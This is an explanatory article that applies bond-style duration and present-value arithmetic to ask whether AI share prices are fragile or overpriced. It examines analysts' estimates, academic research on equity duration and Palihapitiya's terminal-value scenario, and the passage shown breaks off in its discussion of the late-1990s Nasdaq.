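# Do AI share prices assume a decade of certainty? The duration argument and the bubble debate

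## How AI shares are valued and the argument about them

AI shares are shares in companies that earn money from artificial intelligence or expect to. These companies are chipmakers, data centre operators, and AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the most advanced models. Like any share, each is worth today what investors expect the company to earn over the rest of its life, with distant earnings counting for less than near ones. Investors and economists have disagreed since at least 2025 about whether these shares are overpriced.

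One position in that dispute, the duration argument, is that much of the value of AI shares comes from earnings expected many years from now, and depends on investors believing that purchases of computing power will keep growing and that the labs will become profitable. A modest loss of confidence in either belief can therefore cause a large fall in the price. "Duration" is a term from the bond market, where it measures how long an investor waits on average to be paid.

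### Where a subscriber's dollar goes

Suppose a subscriber pays OpenAI a dollar to use ChatGPT. OpenAI spends much of that dollar on computing power, most of which it rents. It may rent from a hyperscaler, one of the few very large companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta) that build and run data centres at global scale. It may also rent from a specialist such as CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents out access to them (Newsday, *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain*, 2026). The cloud company uses the rent to pay for electricity, buildings and chips. It orders the chips from designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which pay a manufacturer, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to make them.

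| Link in the chain | What it sells | Examples | Can the public buy shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lab | Subscriptions and access to models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | OpenAI: no. Anthropic: since 19 November 2026. DeepMind: only as part of Alphabet |
| Cloud company | Rented computing power | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Oracle, CoreWeave | Yes |
| Chipmaker | AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | Yes |
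| Chip factory | Manufacturing for chipmakers | TSMC | Yes |

Money passes along this chain from the subscriber to the factory, but the factory makes the chip, and the cloud company buys and installs it, before any subscriber has paid to use it. Chip sales this year therefore depend on forecasts of what users will pay in later years.

Not all the money comes from users. Ren and Reinicke (2026), in *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?*, noted in January that OpenAI had committed more than $1 trillion to infrastructure while still unprofitable, and that money was moving back and forth between OpenAI and a few listed technology companies as investment and spending. A supplier that invests in a lab can get part of its money back as orders. While that lasts, chip revenue can grow faster than the subscription revenue that must eventually pay for the chips.

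Until recently, ordinary investors could buy a stake in an AI lab only indirectly. Anthropic changed that with a share sale that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic's offer price was $83. Trading opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). On the same number of shares, that is about $1.75 trillion, so the company's market value fell by roughly a quarter of a trillion dollars within an afternoon.

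OpenAI is still private and may list next year, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Investors who want exposure to it use substitutes such as SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that bought into OpenAI early.

### From future cash to a price today

A dollar due next year is worth less than a dollar now, because a dollar now can earn a return in the meantime. If investors require 10% a year, $91 today grows to $100 in a year, so $91 is the present value of that $100. For $100 due in two years, divide by 1.10 twice, which gives $83. For three years, divide three times, which gives $75. A company that will pay its owners $100 in each of the next three years and then close is worth the sum, $249. In general, with C for the cash in each year and r for the yearly return:

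Present value = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³

The rate r is the discount rate, the yearly return investors require. It is the sum of the yield on a safe government bond and the equity premium, the extra return investors want for holding shares instead. The ten-year US Treasury bond yielded 5.02% on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). An investor who wants a premium of five percentage points for the added risk of shares would use a discount rate of about 10%.

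The C in the formula is free cash flow, the cash a company has left after operating costs and capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips). CFA Institute's *Repricing the AI Narrative* (2026), a blog post from the professional body for investment analysts, equates a firm's value with the present value of its future free cash flows. Free cash flow and profit can differ widely during a building boom. Say a cloud company pays a chipmaker $50 billion for chips that it expects to use for five years. It deducts $10 billion a year from profit but pays the whole $50 billion this year. The chipmaker counts the whole $50 billion as revenue this year. Both companies can report healthy profits while the buyer is short of cash. The CFA Institute post says analysts should adjust earnings when costs come early and benefits accrue slowly, because otherwise near-term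 profit looks better than it is.

The timing of the cash matters as much as the amount. Unlike the steady company above, a builder might spend $60 in its first year, break even in its second and expect $400 in its third.

| | Steady company | Builder |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in years 1, 2 and 3 | $100, $100, $100 | −$60, $0, $400 |
| Value today at 10% | $249 | $246 |
| Effect of a third-year forecast one quarter lower | −7.6% | −30.5% |
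| Effect of a discount rate of 11% instead of 10% | −1.7% | −3.1% |

At first the two companies are worth nearly the same, but cutting the third-year forecast by a quarter lowers the steady company's value by less than 8% and the builder's by more than 30%. The builder's value falls by more than the forecast does because its $60 outlay stays the same when expected revenue falls. Hyperscalers and labs in the middle of a build-out look more like the builder than the steady company, though hyperscalers also have large older businesses that bring in cash now.

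Few investors quote present values in conversation. They use the forward multiple, which is a share's price divided by the earnings per share that analysts forecast for the next twelve months. A $200 share with forecast earnings of $8 has a forward multiple of 25. Even if the company paid out all of those earnings, the buyer would recover only 4% of the price. The other 96% would have to come from later years' earnings or from selling the share. The multiple uses only one year's forecast, so it doesn't show how long the earnings will last. A chipmaker's earnings for next year depend on next year's data-centre budgets, so a low multiple may mean that the share is cheap or that investors expect those budgets to fall afterwards.

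### How large the AI-exposed companies are

Nvidia was worth $4.93 trillion at the close on 30 October 2026, just behind Apple at $5.03 trillion (The Straits Times, *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world's most valuable company*, 2026). Nvidia has fallen considerably since, and by 4 December its shares were down 25% for the year (Tangermann, *Nvidia Stock Slaughtered After Jensen Huang's Disastrous Testimony*, 2026). The ten biggest companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, made up almost 40% of the index in September, up from 17% in 2015 (Carlson, *It's a Concentrated World*, 2026). A wider basket of 41 AI-related companies, including eight utilities, made up 48.68% in October (Bianco, *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, 2026). The September and October percentages predate the November fall in AI shares.

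### The duration argument in four premises

No one writer is responsible for the whole argument. Its parts are scattered across analysts' notes and market reports, and assembled they come to this:

1. Most of the value of AI shares comes from cash that investors expect many years from now.
2. That cash depends on continued growth in purchases of computing power and on the labs becoming profitable.
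3. Investors can change their beliefs about both quickly.
4. Present prices allow too little for the chance that either belief is wrong.

Therefore small changes of belief move prices a great deal, and present prices are fragile, or too high, or both.

The CFA Institute post has the clearest statement of the claim about distant cash. Analysts usually forecast a company's cash flow year by year for a limited period, then put a single figure, the terminal value, on everything after that. According to the post, the terminal value often makes up most of a firm's estimated worth, so a hopeful assumption about AI in the long-term growth rate can badly distort the result. The post is about companies in general, and adds only that the multiples of reputed AI winners have often risen before any visible improvement in cash flow. That fits the premise, but the post doesn't give a figure for how much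 of Nvidia's or Microsoft's price comes from cash expected after any given year.

The premise that AI shares depend on computing purchases and lab profits is close to a description of the payment chain. Newsday reported on 4 December that investors' deeper worry is whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the chips and data centres. But chip purchases and lab profits need not rise together, because one company's cost is another's revenue. A lab could become profitable by using far fewer chips, which would be good for its owners and bad for Nvidia's. Or chip purchases could keep rising for years while the labs lose money, provided that investors keep covering the losses. Over a long enough period, however, both depend on someone outside the chain paying for it all.

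Heavy use of AI would not be enough to establish the second premise either, because that premise requires AI to succeed on time and to bring profit to these particular companies. The CFA Institute post argues that where competing AI tools are much alike, rivals will compete away the extra revenue and customers will keep the gain. Brian Levitt, a strategist at the fund manager Invesco, told Ren and Reinicke that builders may for a time put up more infrastructure than the economy needs, as they did with railways, and that the technology can still turn out to be as useful as promised.

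Investors' beliefs can change quickly. *Nvidia spy drama sparks second stock market shock in a week* (Rahman, 2026) reports that AI shares lost billions of dollars two days after the US midterm elections of 3 November, on fears that the Democrats' victory would slow data-centre construction, and recovered some of the loss the next day. No company's current earnings had changed. On 4 December investors learned that OpenAI's revenue was running nearly 20% below its internal target. SoftBank's shares were up 15% early in the Tokyo session but finished it down 7%. In New York, AMD closed down 8.02% and Broadcom 7.82%, according to The Brussels Times.

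Newsday reported that more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day, although the index dropped 1.5%. Treasury yields fell from 5.08% to 5.02%, according to Xinhua, and lower yields by themselves raise present values. So higher interest rates cannot explain the fall. Investors must have expected less cash from AI companies or demanded a larger premium for the risk of holding them.

Nvidia is a poorer example, despite the size of its share-price moves. Its 7.81% fall on 4 December followed a report that it would miss the deadline for its quarterly filing and a Senate hearing the day before, where its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions about chips diverted to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Huang's Return Fails to Ease Doubts as Nvidia Shares Slide* (2026) reports that the shares jumped more than 30% on 23 November on Huang's return to the job and were down about 8% the next day.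 These swings have more to do with Nvidia's leadership and legal risks than with long-run demand for computing power.

The claim that prices allow too little for failure has the weakest published support. The CFA Institute post comes closest to supporting it, saying that AI brings new risks which "may not be fully reflected in market pricing". It lists bad decisions by opaque models, changing regulation, and operational failures such as security breaches, but not a collapse in chip orders. The word "may" also makes the post weak support for the claim.

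However, investors in a December 2025 Bank of America poll, cited by Ren and Reinicke, named an AI bubble as the biggest "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very damaging event. Investors who name a danger first have presumably considered it when deciding what to pay. Venu Krishna, head of US equity strategy at Barclays, told Ren and Reinicke that such scrutiny is healthy and makes a crash less likely. That probably goes too far, since an investor can worry about a fall and still hold the shares, hoping to sell in time. But the poll is evidence that investors have not simply forgotten about the possibility of failure.

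### Fragile prices and prices that are too high

The argument concludes that AI share prices are fragile and that they are too high, which are separate claims. A price is fragile if a small change in belief would move it a lot. It is too high if it exceeds the present value of the cash that a well-informed investor would expect. Three premises are enough to show that prices are fragile: the cash is distant, prices depend on the two beliefs, and beliefs change quickly. Showing that prices are too high also requires the premise that they allow too little for failure.

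Whether a company is overpriced is a separate question from how sensitive its value is to forecasts. Suppose the builder has an 80% chance of earning $400 in the third year and a 20% chance of earning nothing. Its expected cash that year is then $320, and the company is worth $186 today. If it trades at $246, buyers are treating the $400 as certain and paying about a third too much. If it trades at $186, the price is right but still fragile, because a drop in the chance of success from 80% to 70% would lower the correct price by 16%. The steady company, worth $249, would be overpriced at $300, but a modest change in its third-year forecast would have little effect on its value.

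The fall in chip shares on 4 December is thus good evidence that the shares are fragile but almost no evidence that they are overpriced, because bad news lowers a correct price as well as an inflated one. The same is true of concentration. With nearly half the S&P 500 in AI-related companies, anyone who owns an index fund has a large stake in the two beliefs, whether or not the shares are fairly priced. Carlson cites work by Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan of Morgan Stanley which found that the index returned more than average while concentration was rising and less than average while it was falling. The direction of concentration therefore matters to investors, but it does not show what any of the companies is worth.

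Showing that prices are too high takes a different kind of evidence. Analysts would need to estimate, without using share prices, how likely the growth in computing purchases and the labs' profits are, then compare that with the likelihood the prices imply. Such estimates are much harder to get than a record of bad days on the stock market.

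## How much of a share's price lies in the distant future

The duration argument starts from the claim that most of the value of AI shares comes from cash the companies will generate many years from now. Simple arithmetic shows that this is true of most shares, including those of dull companies. The questions specific to AI shares are how much further away their cash is than usual, and how much of their price depends on fast growth continuing.

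### A company that grows at a constant rate

Suppose a company will pay its owners D dollars next year, and the payment then grows at a yearly rate g without end. Investors require a return of r. The price P is the sum of the present values:

P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term equals the one before it times (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as growth is slower than the required return, that ratio is below one and the sum is finite. Multiplying both sides by the ratio turns the right-hand side into the same series without its first term:

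P × (1 + g)/(1 + r) = P − D/(1 + r)

Solving for P gives the constant-growth formula:

P = D/(r − g)

With a required return of 9% and growth of 5%, a company that will pay $1 next year is worth $25. With growth of 4%, it is worth $20. Lowering growth by one percentage point therefore cuts the price by a fifth, even though next year's payment is the same.

Ten years from now this company will look just as it does today, except that its payments will be (1 + g)¹⁰ times as large. The value today of everything after year ten is therefore the whole price times

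((1 + g)/(1 + r))¹⁰

At a 9% required return, 57% of a share's price comes from value beyond year ten if the company grows 3% a year, and 69% if it grows 5%. Even if the company never grows, the figure is 42%.

The average wait for the cash, weighting each payment by its present value, is (1 + r)/(r − g), or 18 years at 3% growth and 27 years at 5%. Dividing by 1 + r gives 1/(r − g), the version of duration that measures how far the price moves when the required return changes. For the company growing at 5% it is 25, so the price falls by about 2.4% if the required return rises by a tenth of a percentage point. A tenth of a point less growth has the same effect, because the formula depends only on the gap between r and g.

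The expression 1/(r − g) is also the price divided by next year's cash. In this simple model, a share's multiple therefore equals its duration, which measures how sensitive its price is to beliefs. A share that trades at 25 times next year's cash has a duration of 25.

### When fast growth brings the cash closer

Few AI companies will grow at one rate forever, and when growth varies, fast growth is less closely linked to a long wait. The last two companies in this table grow quickly for a time and then stop growing. All five have a required return of 9%.

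| Company's cash flow | Price per $1 of next year's cash | Average wait | Share of value beyond year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never grows | $11 | 12 years | 42% |
| Grows 3% a year for ever | $17 | 18 years | 57% |
| Grows 5% a year for ever | $25 | 27 years | 69% |
| Grows 25% a year until year ten, then 4% | $84 | 26 years | 78% |
| Doubles in year two, halves in year five, then stays level | $13 | 11 years | 35% |

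The company growing at 25% has more of its value beyond year ten than any other in the table, yet its average wait is slightly shorter than that of the company growing at 5% for ever. The price of a share like this depends far more on whether the boom lasts five years or ten than on what happens in the 2050s. If the fast growth stops after year five instead of year ten, the price drops from $84 to $39, a loss of 53%. Reducing the final growth rate from 4% to 3% lowers the price by only 14%.

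The company whose cash doubles and then halves has a shorter duration than one that never grows, because buyers pay extra for three very good years that are close. A chipmaker would be in this position if its customers were building a stock of data centres and later bought only replacements. The premise that most of the value is distant would then be false for it. Its price could still fall if investors lost faith in the boom, but they would learn within a few years whether they were right.

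### Goldman Sachs's estimate for the whole market

In late April 2026, Goldman Sachs analysts estimated that terminal value, meaning profits expected more than ten years ahead, made up about 75% of the S&P 500's equity value. That percentage was close to a 25-year high, and the analysts compared it with earlier periods of growing optimism, including the dot-com boom, Siddarth S reported for Reuters.

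A large terminal value is not by itself a sign of a bubble, because even slow-growing companies have well over half their value in profits beyond year ten. A company with 5% growth has 69% of its value in profits after 2036. In the bank's own breakdown, reported in GMT Eight's *AI Disruption Reshapes US Equity Valuations* (2026), terminal value makes up 84% of enterprise value for high-growth companies, 72% for the index and 59% for low-growth companies. Enterprise value includes a company's debt as well as its shares, so the index figure is a little below 75%. The 25-year high is more useful to an investor than the 75% figure, because only the excess over the usual level is informative.

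Goldman's analysts connect the excess with optimism about long-term growth, but in the formula the terminal share also rises when investors accept a lower return. For a company growing at 3%, lowering the required return from 9% to 8% raises the share beyond year ten from 57% to 62%, even if the growth forecast stays the same. The bank also did not treat its figure as proof of overpricing. In the same month, its chief US equity strategist, Ben Snider, described the index's multiple of about 21 times earnings as reasonable or close to fair value, given near-record profits (Goldman Sachs, 2026).

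Estimates of sensitivity to growth are more useful to the duration argument. Goldman's analysts calculated that one percentage point less long-term growth would lower enterprise value by about 15% for the index and 29% for high-growth companies. The 15% is consistent with the constant-growth formula, which gives a fall of 14% for a company growing at 3% and 20% for one growing at 5%. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier Goldman calculation that the index's multiple would fall by 15% to 20% if long-term growth estimates returned to their early 2023 levels.

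The 29% is more troubling. In the constant-growth model, a one-point drop in growth cuts a company's share price that much only if its required return exceeds its growth rate by about 2.5 points. With a 9% required return, the company would have to grow at 6.5% for ever, and would eventually outgrow the economy. Such growth has to end, and the price depends heavily on a guess about when. Few companies help investors make that guess. GMT Eight reports that only 5% of S&P 500 companies discussed financial measures more than five years ahead in recent earnings calls, and that most of these were utilities and property companies.

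One of Goldman's findings counts against the duration argument. Since 1990, near-term expectations have explained about three times as much of the quarterly variation in multiples as long-term expectations, because long-term forecasts adjust slowly. Long-term growth expectations still best explain why one company has a higher multiple than another, with about three times the influence of recent earnings growth. The distant future is therefore a large part of a share's price, but that part has usually changed fairly little. The software shares that fell early in 2026 while near-term earnings forecasts held up were an exception.

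### How researchers measure the wait

Measuring a share's duration means forecasting its payments, because no contract fixes them as it does a bond's. Dechow, Sloan and Soliman (2004), in *Implied Equity Duration*, used company accounts to forecast ten years of payments, assuming that a company's return on equity drifts towards 12% and its growth towards 6%. They treated the part of the market price that this forecast didn't explain as the value of a level stream of payments starting after year ten. At their 12% discount rate, that stream has a duration of 19.3 years.

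Their two worked examples come from 1999. Alaska Air's forecast cash over the first ten years was worth 64% of its share price, and its duration was 10.0 years. Amazon was losing money, and its forecast cash over the same period was worth minus 21% of its share price. Cash after year ten therefore had to be worth 121% of the price, and Amazon's duration was 23.0 years. The average duration across nearly 127,000 yearly observations of US companies from 1961 to 1999 was 15.1 years.

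Dechow and colleagues also found that shares with a duration of less than a year returned 33.8% on average over the following year, while those with durations of 16 to 20 years returned 9.7%. They offered two explanations. Investors with long horizons may accept lower returns on long-duration shares because these spare them from reinvesting cash at unknown future rates. Or investors may become overexcited about glamorous companies, pay too much for their shares and earn poor returns later.

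The method cannot easily separate these explanations, because it starts from the market price. If investors bid a share up for no good reason, the ten-year forecast covers less of the price and the measured duration gets longer, just as it would if the company's cash were truly distant. Applying the method to an AI company today will give a long duration, but it won't show whether the distant cash is likely to arrive.

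Weber (2016), in *Cash flow duration and the term structure of equity returns*, found evidence for overpricing. The gap in returns between short- and long-duration shares was three times larger after periods of high investor sentiment. It also appeared only among shares that are hard to sell short, where sceptics cannot easily push the price down by betting on a fall. A preference for long-lasting investments would not obviously produce either pattern.

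In *Duration-Driven Returns*, Gormsen and Lazarus (2023) measured duration without using share prices. They predicted each company's growth from its profitability, its investment, how strongly its shares move with the market, and the proportion of earnings it pays out. They sorted US companies into ten groups, with durations from 15 to 59 years. Between 1929 and 2019, the shortest-duration group returned 0.67% a month more than Treasury bills and the longest 0.55%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the much larger gap in the 2004 paper therefore probably reflects high share prices rather than long durations.

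The longest-duration shares did swing much more with the market, however, and their owners earned no extra return for it. Gormsen and Lazarus found that the longest group earned 0.49% a month less than its market risk warranted, and the shortest earned 0.30% more. Analysts were also too optimistic about the long-duration companies, forecasting growth of 16% a year for the longest group, whose dividends grew by 7%. The comparison is rough because the forecasts cover only the years since 1981, while the dividends go back to 1929.

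Gormsen and Lazarus's best evidence comes from dividend futures, contracts that pay whatever dividend a particular company distributes in a particular year. These let them compare returns on the same company's dividends in different years. Across 190 companies from 2010 to 2019, the risk-adjusted return was about 8% a year on dividends one year away and about 4% on those four years away. At each horizon, returns were nearly the same for fast- and slow-growing companies. This is good evidence that timing itself affects returns, although terminal value depends on cash flows much further away than four years. Gormsen and Lazarus also leave open the possibility that investors overreact to growth.

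In *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, Gormsen and Lazarus (2025) estimate that the US market as a whole has a duration of about 20 years, which they consider a likely lower bound. In the constant-growth model, a duration of 20 years corresponds to a 9% required return and 4% growth, with 63% of the value beyond year ten. Gormsen and Lazarus warn that duration doesn't predict how far shares move with every change in interest rates, since rates often change for reasons that also affect growth or risk.

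A long duration can protect a share as well as endanger it. Quantpedia's *Implied Equity Duration as a Measure of Pandemic Shutdown Risk* summarises research which found that long-duration shares held up better than short-duration ones at the start of the 2020 coronavirus lockdown, which mainly threatened near-term cash. Under the formula, next year's payment makes up 8% of the value of a company that never grows but less than 4% of the value of one growing at 5%. Losing one year of AI revenue would therefore do little direct damage to a long-duration share. A one-day drop of 8% in such a share, like AMD's on 4 December, is too large to reflect one lost year alone.

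### When AI shortens other companies' futures

Faith in AI lengthens the expected future of the companies that sell it, but it may shorten that of other companies. Chamath Palihapitiya, founder of the investment firm Social Capital and co-host of the *All-In* podcast, took this idea to its extreme in *The Collapse Of Terminal Value*, posted on X on 16 March 2026. Forbes covered the post the same day, and *If AI Makes Every Moat Temporary* (2026) excerpts the Forbes article. Palihapitiya presents his case as a thought exercise, not a forecast.

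He imagines AI making it so cheap to overtake an established company that no competitive advantage, or "moat", lasts long. Whoever uses AI to displace an incumbent soon faces a rival with a better model. Investors can no longer forecast any company's cash flow beyond about five years, so they stop paying for later cash flow.

He starts with a stable company that does not grow. A Treasury yield of 4.5% and an equity premium of 4% to 5% give a required return of about 9%, which implies a price of 10 to 12 times yearly free cash flow. He then adds a yearly probability that AI makes the company obsolete. At 20% a year, the company's expected life is five years, and five equal yearly payments are worth 3.9 times one year's payment. The multiple is about 6.5 at 10% and about 2.8 at 30%. The S&P 500 companies produce about $2.8 trillion of free cash flow a year and are worth about $58 trillion.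 At five times free cash flow, they would be worth $14 trillion, a fall of roughly 75%.

The arithmetic contains a slip that makes his multiples too high. He treats a company with a 20% yearly chance of failing as if it would last exactly five years, but it may fail in the first year or last for decades. If r is the discount rate and p is the yearly probability of failure, the company's value without growth is 1/(r + p) times its yearly cash. At 20%, that gives a multiple of 3.4 rather than his 3.9. Including growth does not justify the price either. A company that grows 5% a year until it fails, with a 10% chance of failing each year, is worth about 7 times its yearly cash, compared with 25 times if it were certain to survive.

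The scenario therefore depends on the yearly probability that a company fails, for which Palihapitiya offers little evidence. He suggests that anything below 10% is hard to reconcile with what people in the AI industry say about the pace of change. At 10% a year, 65% of companies would fail within ten years. People who sell AI have an interest in making it sound that powerful, and their predictions about technology are not estimates of how many companies will fail.

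A review by the investment research firm Morningstar gave a much milder result. *AI isn't an economic moat killer, but it will disrupt industries* reports that analysts re-examined 132 companies and lowered the moat ratings of 40. Payroll services, IT services and enterprise software did worst. Of the 22 companies that lost a "wide" rating, 20 still have a "narrow" one, which in Morningstar's system means a competitive advantage that should last at least ten years. Two companies rose from narrow to wide because of network effects and their position in the infrastructure that others build on. These ratings are also opinions about the future, but the analysts assessed each company individually.

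Palihapitiya's historical cases are newspapers after 2005, shops after 2016, oil companies after 2019 and New York taxi medallions. In each, investors cut the price to a few years' worth of cash flow while the business was still earning money. Oil is a poor example for his argument, because the end that investors expected did not come, and the large oil companies earned record profits in 2022. In the other three cases, customers moved to competitors, as advertisers went online, shoppers went to Amazon and taxi passengers went to Uber.

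A market-wide figure such as Goldman's 75% can stay the same even when beliefs about AI change the duration of individual companies' shares. Take two companies, each worth $100, of which $70 lies beyond year ten. Investors come to believe that AI will let company B take half of company A's distant business. A is now worth $65 and B $135. The proportion of value beyond year ten has fallen to 54% for A, shortening its duration, and risen to 78% for B, lengthening its duration. For the two together it is still 70%, and an investor who owns both has lost nothing.

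For the whole index to fall by 75%, the profits would have to leave its companies altogether. They could go to private companies or to new ones that index investors must pay to buy into. Or competition could force companies to cut prices, so that customers get the gains instead, as the CFA Institute post predicts where AI tools are much alike. Either is possible for part of the market. Palihapitiya also considers a smaller shock, a 30% to 40% fall in terminal values. If terminal value is 75% of the price, the index would fall by 22% to 30%, which is about the size of an ordinary bear market, though he calls even this the biggest structural shift in capital markets since the postwar era.

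Palihapitiya points out that the extreme version also undermines itself. Companies are spending $300 billion to $500 billion a year on AI infrastructure, which he thinks makes sense only if the returns last seven to fifteen years. If investors refused to pay for distant cash, the spending would stop, AI would improve more slowly and moats would start to look durable again. He therefore expects repeated scares and recoveries rather than a permanent collapse. He probably overstates how much of the spending would stop. Equipment that costs $100 and brings in $30 a year for five years is worth $117 at a 9% return, so it would be worth buying even if investors paid nothing for cash beyond year five.

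His paradox is most awkward for people who own shares in AI labs. If a better model can displace any company within five years, it can displace OpenAI or Anthropic. Shareholders paying a price that depends on decades of profit therefore need a reason to think the labs are an exception. *Up the Stack*, by Narayanan and Kapur, gives one. The labs need not remain sellers of interchangeable models, it argues, because they are already moving into products built on those models, which customers may find hard to leave. Narayanan and Kapur regard this as a danger to competition, but it would give shareholders the long-lasting profits they are paying for.

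Chipmakers don't need any particular lab to last, because each challenger that overtook the leader would have to buy or rent computing power too.

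## Whether a price can assume certainty

Saying that investors have "priced in certainty" is a stronger claim than saying that AI share prices allow too little for failure, and taken literally it is almost always wrong. An investor who doesn't mind risk would pay $100 for a share that is certain to pay $100 next month, and the same for one that has a one-in-four chance of paying $400 and otherwise pays nothing. A high price can come from modest confidence in a very large success, so the price alone doesn't show how confident the buyers are.

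News affects the two shares differently. If the chance of the $400 falls from 25% to 20%, the risky share drops to $80, while the safe one should not move. Investors who had been certain of AI's success would have had no reason to sell AMD and Broadcom on 4 December because of the report on OpenAI's revenue. This isn't conclusive, since people can be certain one day and have doubts the next, but how easily AI shares fall on bad news suggests that their owners are already unsure.

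If investors were literally certain of future cash, they would also discount it at the Treasury yield of 5.02%, because they would want no extra return for risk. At that rate, cash that was certain to grow 4% a year forever would be worth 98 times next year's payment. Nvidia traded at 12.1 times its expected earnings for the next twelve months on 11 November, its lowest forward multiple since October 2012, according to Zaidi (2026), in *Nvidia's stock selloff*.

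### What critics can reasonably mean

Three versions of the claim are more defensible. One is that investors require too small a premium for risk. With a Treasury yield of 5% and an equity premium of 4%, a company whose cash grows 5% a year is worth 25 times next year's cash. If investors settle for a premium of 3%, it is worth 33 times. Those who pay 33 times know they may lose money, but they accept less compensation for that risk. Whether 3% is too little is partly a matter of taste, which makes this version hard to prove or disprove.

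Another possibility is that investors underestimate the risk of interruption, in which the expected cash stops for good. A war, a ban or a much cheaper technique could do that to an AI company. Underestimating this risk would be a mistake about facts, because investors would be expecting too much cash on average.

The last version is that the price holds only if investors keep believing in the company for years. For an investor who buys shares in the company worth 25 times next year's cash and plans to sell after five years, the five payments account for only 17% of the price. The other 83% depends on what the next buyer will pay. If buyers at that point will pay only 16 times the following year's cash, the investor earns less than 1% a year, even though the company has paid every dollar it was forecast to pay. The same is true of dull companies, so AI shares differ only if belief in them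 is more likely to change or has further to fall.

### What a small yearly risk does to a price

Palihapitiya's scenario of collapsing terminal values used failure rates of 10% to 30% a year, but much smaller rates also have a large effect. Let h be the interruption risk, the probability in each year that the cash ends for good. Next year's dollar now arrives with probability 1 − h. Each later payment is worth the one before it times (1 + g)(1 − h)/(1 + r), because the company has to survive one more year to make it. Adding up the payments gives

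P = (1 − h)/(r − g + h(1 + g))

With no interruption risk, this is the constant-growth formula. The table uses a required return of 9% and growth of 5%.

| Yearly interruption risk | Price per $1 of next year's cash | Chance of lasting ten years | Discount rate that gives the same price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $25.0 | 100% | 9.0% |
| 1% | $19.6 | 90% | 10.1% |
| 2% | $16.1 | 82% | 11.2% |
| 5% | $10.3 | 60% | 14.7% |

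A yearly risk of 2% takes 36% off the price. The risk acts like a higher discount rate because both compound. Discounting at 9% divides a payment by 1.09 for every year of waiting, and the risk multiplies the expected payment by 0.98 for every year. Together, these equal dividing by about 1.112 a year, so investors should value the company as if it were perfectly safe and they required a return of 11.2% instead of 9%.

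More than half of the 36% loss comes from risk after year ten, a period investors seldom discuss. If the 2% risk applied only for the next ten years and then vanished, the price would be $21.1, a fall of 16%. An investor who thinks AI companies will be safe once they have survived the next decade should therefore pay much more than one who thinks they will always face this risk.

The formula assumes that owners lose everything when the cash stops. If they could salvage half of what the company would have been worth, a 2% risk would lower the price only to about $19. An event that ended demand for AI computing would hit every AI share at once, so investors would probably want a larger premium for that risk than for one limited to a single company, on top of the allowance for lost cash.

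An outsider can't easily tell whether investors have overlooked the risk of interruption or accepted a small premium for bearing it. Someone who pays $25 for the company in the table, when the true risk is 2% a year, will earn 6.8% a year on average instead of 9%. The price is the same whether that investor overlooked the risk or knew about it and was content with 6.8%. Similarly, an analyst who leaves an explicit failure probability out of a spreadsheet hasn't necessarily ignored failure. A discount rate of 11.2% on forecasts that assume success already allows for the 2% risk, so adding it separately would count it twice.

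### Why uncertainty about growth can raise a price

Interruption risk lowers a share price because it lowers the cash investors can expect on average. Uncertainty about the growth rate can raise it. In *Stock Valuation and Learning about Profitability* (2003), the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi showed that a company's market value, relative to its accounting value, rises with uncertainty about its average future profitability.

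The constant-growth formula shows why. At a 9% required return, a company certain to grow 4% a year is worth 20 times next year's cash. Suppose instead that its growth rate is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, which still averages 4%. The company is then worth 14.3 times next year's cash in the first case and 33.3 times in the second, for an average of 23.8. Faster growth raises the value more than slower growth lowers it because growth compounds. Thirty years from now, the average payment across the two cases is 15% larger than it would be with steady 4% growth.

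Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* gives a more extreme example, with a 10% discount rate and a dividend of $1. If growth is certain to be 5%, the share is worth $20. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the share is worth $55.56. If the chance of the high rate then slips from 50% to 40%, the value falls 16% to $46.67, even though the share was not overpriced before.

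The result depends heavily on the best outcomes. In Pástor and Veronesi's example, a share is priced at 50 times its dividend and the discount rate is 20%. If investors know the growth rate, it must be 18% to justify that price. If they are unsure, and every rate within a band is equally likely with a standard deviation of four points, average growth of only 13.06% is enough. But that band extends to 19.99%, and the formula gives an infinite price when growth reaches the 20% discount rate. More than 60% of the share's value comes from the top percentage point of the band, which has a 7% chance of occurring. No company can grow at 19% for ever, so most of the price depends on outcomes that cannot happen.

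Interruption risk also shrinks the bonus from uncertainty. In the example with growth of 2% or 6%, uncertainty raises the price by 19%. With an added 2% yearly risk that the cash ends, the uncertain company is worth 15.0 and the steady one 13.8, a bonus of 8%. Very fast growth is worth much less if the company may not survive long enough to benefit from it. People who defend high prices by pointing to an uncertain but enormous future must therefore also assume that the companies will last.

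### The Nasdaq at its peak

Pástor and Veronesi tested the idea on the dot-com boom in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2004, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2006). In their model, which is fuller than the constant-growth formula, a company's advantage in profitability fades slowly, and sudden competition can end it at any time. When that happens, the company's market value falls to its book value (the accounting value of the shareholders' stake).

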